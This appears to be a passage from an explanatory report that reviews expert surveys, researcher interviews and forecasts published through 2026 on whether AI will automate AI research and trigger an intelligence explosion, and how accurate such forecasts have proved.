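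The overall figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences gave the highest estimates and sent 42 per cent of the replies, while the most-cited authors put the chance at 50 per cent.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results are too optimistic about AI. To check, Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that Bostrom rejected the arguments of earlier believers in a technological singularity and relied on surveys instead, but that many respondents may have believed those same arguments.

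Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Thirty respondents, about 18 per cent, ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to building such machines, but only two said that the chance of such machines existing would never reach 10 per cent. Many of the 30 must have misread the question about methods or answered it carelessly, so 30 isn't a reliable count of people who doubted human ability.

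In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the explosion argument itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15 per cent of those contacted. The argument started from the assumption that AI systems do "nearly all research and development". Improvements in AI would then speed up technology, including AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". AI Impacts asked the researchers, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

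The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)", as it had been in 2016 and 2022. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions after it first outperformed them at every task. The median estimates were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within 30 years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility.

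The median did not move between 2016 and 2023, which is odd given how much AI changed in that time. One explanation is that progress in those years provided little evidence about *r*, the returns to research. Another is that respondents with no firm view chose the middle option. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become more intelligent than people.

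Both surveys asked people to suppose that human-level AI already existed, or that AI already did the research. This takes for granted that humans are intelligent enough, so the answers are mainly about how much progress research produces and what resources are available for it.

Wording also makes a large difference. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. The 2047 date also depended on the form of the question. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance for particular years implied 34 years.

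No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated the questions about an intelligence explosion. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the results from April and May 2026 of surveying a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, which implies only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The definition of AGI covered nearly all office work but not physical work.

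*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour this policy while thinking an intelligence explosion fairly unlikely.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews are better than surveys at finding out why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

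Seventeen of them described much the same path. AI would first become very good at programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of these thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

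One company researcher thought that human time would no longer limit progress once models reached a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Field and colleagues also asked what would show that AI research was about to speed up sharply, or would change people's minds. The milestones included:

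- writing 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks
- completing tasks that take a person 40 hours
- training a model with seven billion adjustable numbers almost without help
- inventing a new method for the later stages of training, and showing that it works on a large model
- making AI researchers ten times as productive
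- judging research ideas in a field the model has not trained on
- working in ways that people cannot understand at all

AI has arguably passed the first milestone, since it has written far longer machine-checked proofs, though a proof is not a working software library. The researcher who discussed the 40-hour milestone thought it was about five doublings away, at four months per doubling, which would put it in spring 2027.

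Interviewees split most clearly by workplace. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought that some conceptual breakthrough was missing. This is the interviews' most relevant finding on whether humans are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, but its relevance is limited, because someone who thinks a breakthrough is missing may still expect people to make it.

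Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched many confident objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join. These explanations may all be true, but they don't show who is right. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, so differences in experience may also explain part of the split.

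The divide isn't absolute. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

The study can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14 per cent) agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through papers on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions. They used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, and staff from the company that makes Claude took part in the study. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the sceptics, stating in one place that all but one participant accepted that AI might improve itself without human help, and in another that two clearly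 dismissed recursive self-improvement.

Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 also mentioned technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. These views are compatible, because a risk can be severe without being likely.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Several people published forecasts in November 2026, after the laboratory reports and during the run of results in mathematics. The predicted dates are for different events, so the forecasts are only roughly comparable.

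| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

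Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent and called the figure provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal AGI" Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, so the forecast doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Legg has expected human-level AI at around this date since at least 2011. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Legg's main reason was that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, rewarding methods that could use more of both.

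Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. A few months earlier, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Part of the reason for the change is evidence from the laboratories, including Anthropic's report that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research by August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

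Toby Ord objected that AI can prove mathematical results but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a laboratory can use a method that works without a theory of why it works. Much of the work is connecting known ideas and persistently trying them, which AI already does well. Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified its central idea, attention.

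The example only partly supports Patel. Researchers at the time had to pick out the idea worth pursuing from many others that have since been forgotten, and AI would also have to do this without hindsight.

Patel told critics that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit videos for the podcast, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But Patel argues that an AI that was good at AI research could fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the systems at the end of that year would be much more general. If so, the starting system could be narrow, which is consistent with Chalmers's algebra. This depends mostly on the returns to research, because the improvements would have to continue at that pace for a whole year.

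In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. This doubt about both returns and resources fits Erdil's earlier estimate of *r* from computer chess, which was a little below 1.

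Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil instead treats the supply of data as a limit on how much AI can speed up AI research.

None of these four doubts that people can build machines that take over AI research. Even LeCun, who argued against Hassabis that human intelligence isn't general, expects machines to surpass it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think the idea is confused seldom publish forecasts. Dreyfus, for example, declined to fill in the questionnaire.

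### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI had done both of the mathematical tasks by 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar mistake in forecasts about programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33 per cent meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

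*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. They had the most to gain from high expectations, but their forecasts were more accurate than most.

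People who chose to take AI Digest's online survey made better forecasts than the expert panels. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores and too low on companies' revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every mental task was 2030. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, says the survey was partly meant to track the view of the future in *AI 2027*, so it probably attracted people who already took that view seriously.

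Opinion can also change faster than the evidence seems to justify. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin recalls that expected dates for AGI moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. By the end of the year, those dates were further away than before the models appeared.

A forecaster's good record on benchmarks is a stronger reason to trust their next benchmark forecast than their view of an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether returns to research hold up after AI has taken over the research, and nobody has yet been able to test a forecast about that.
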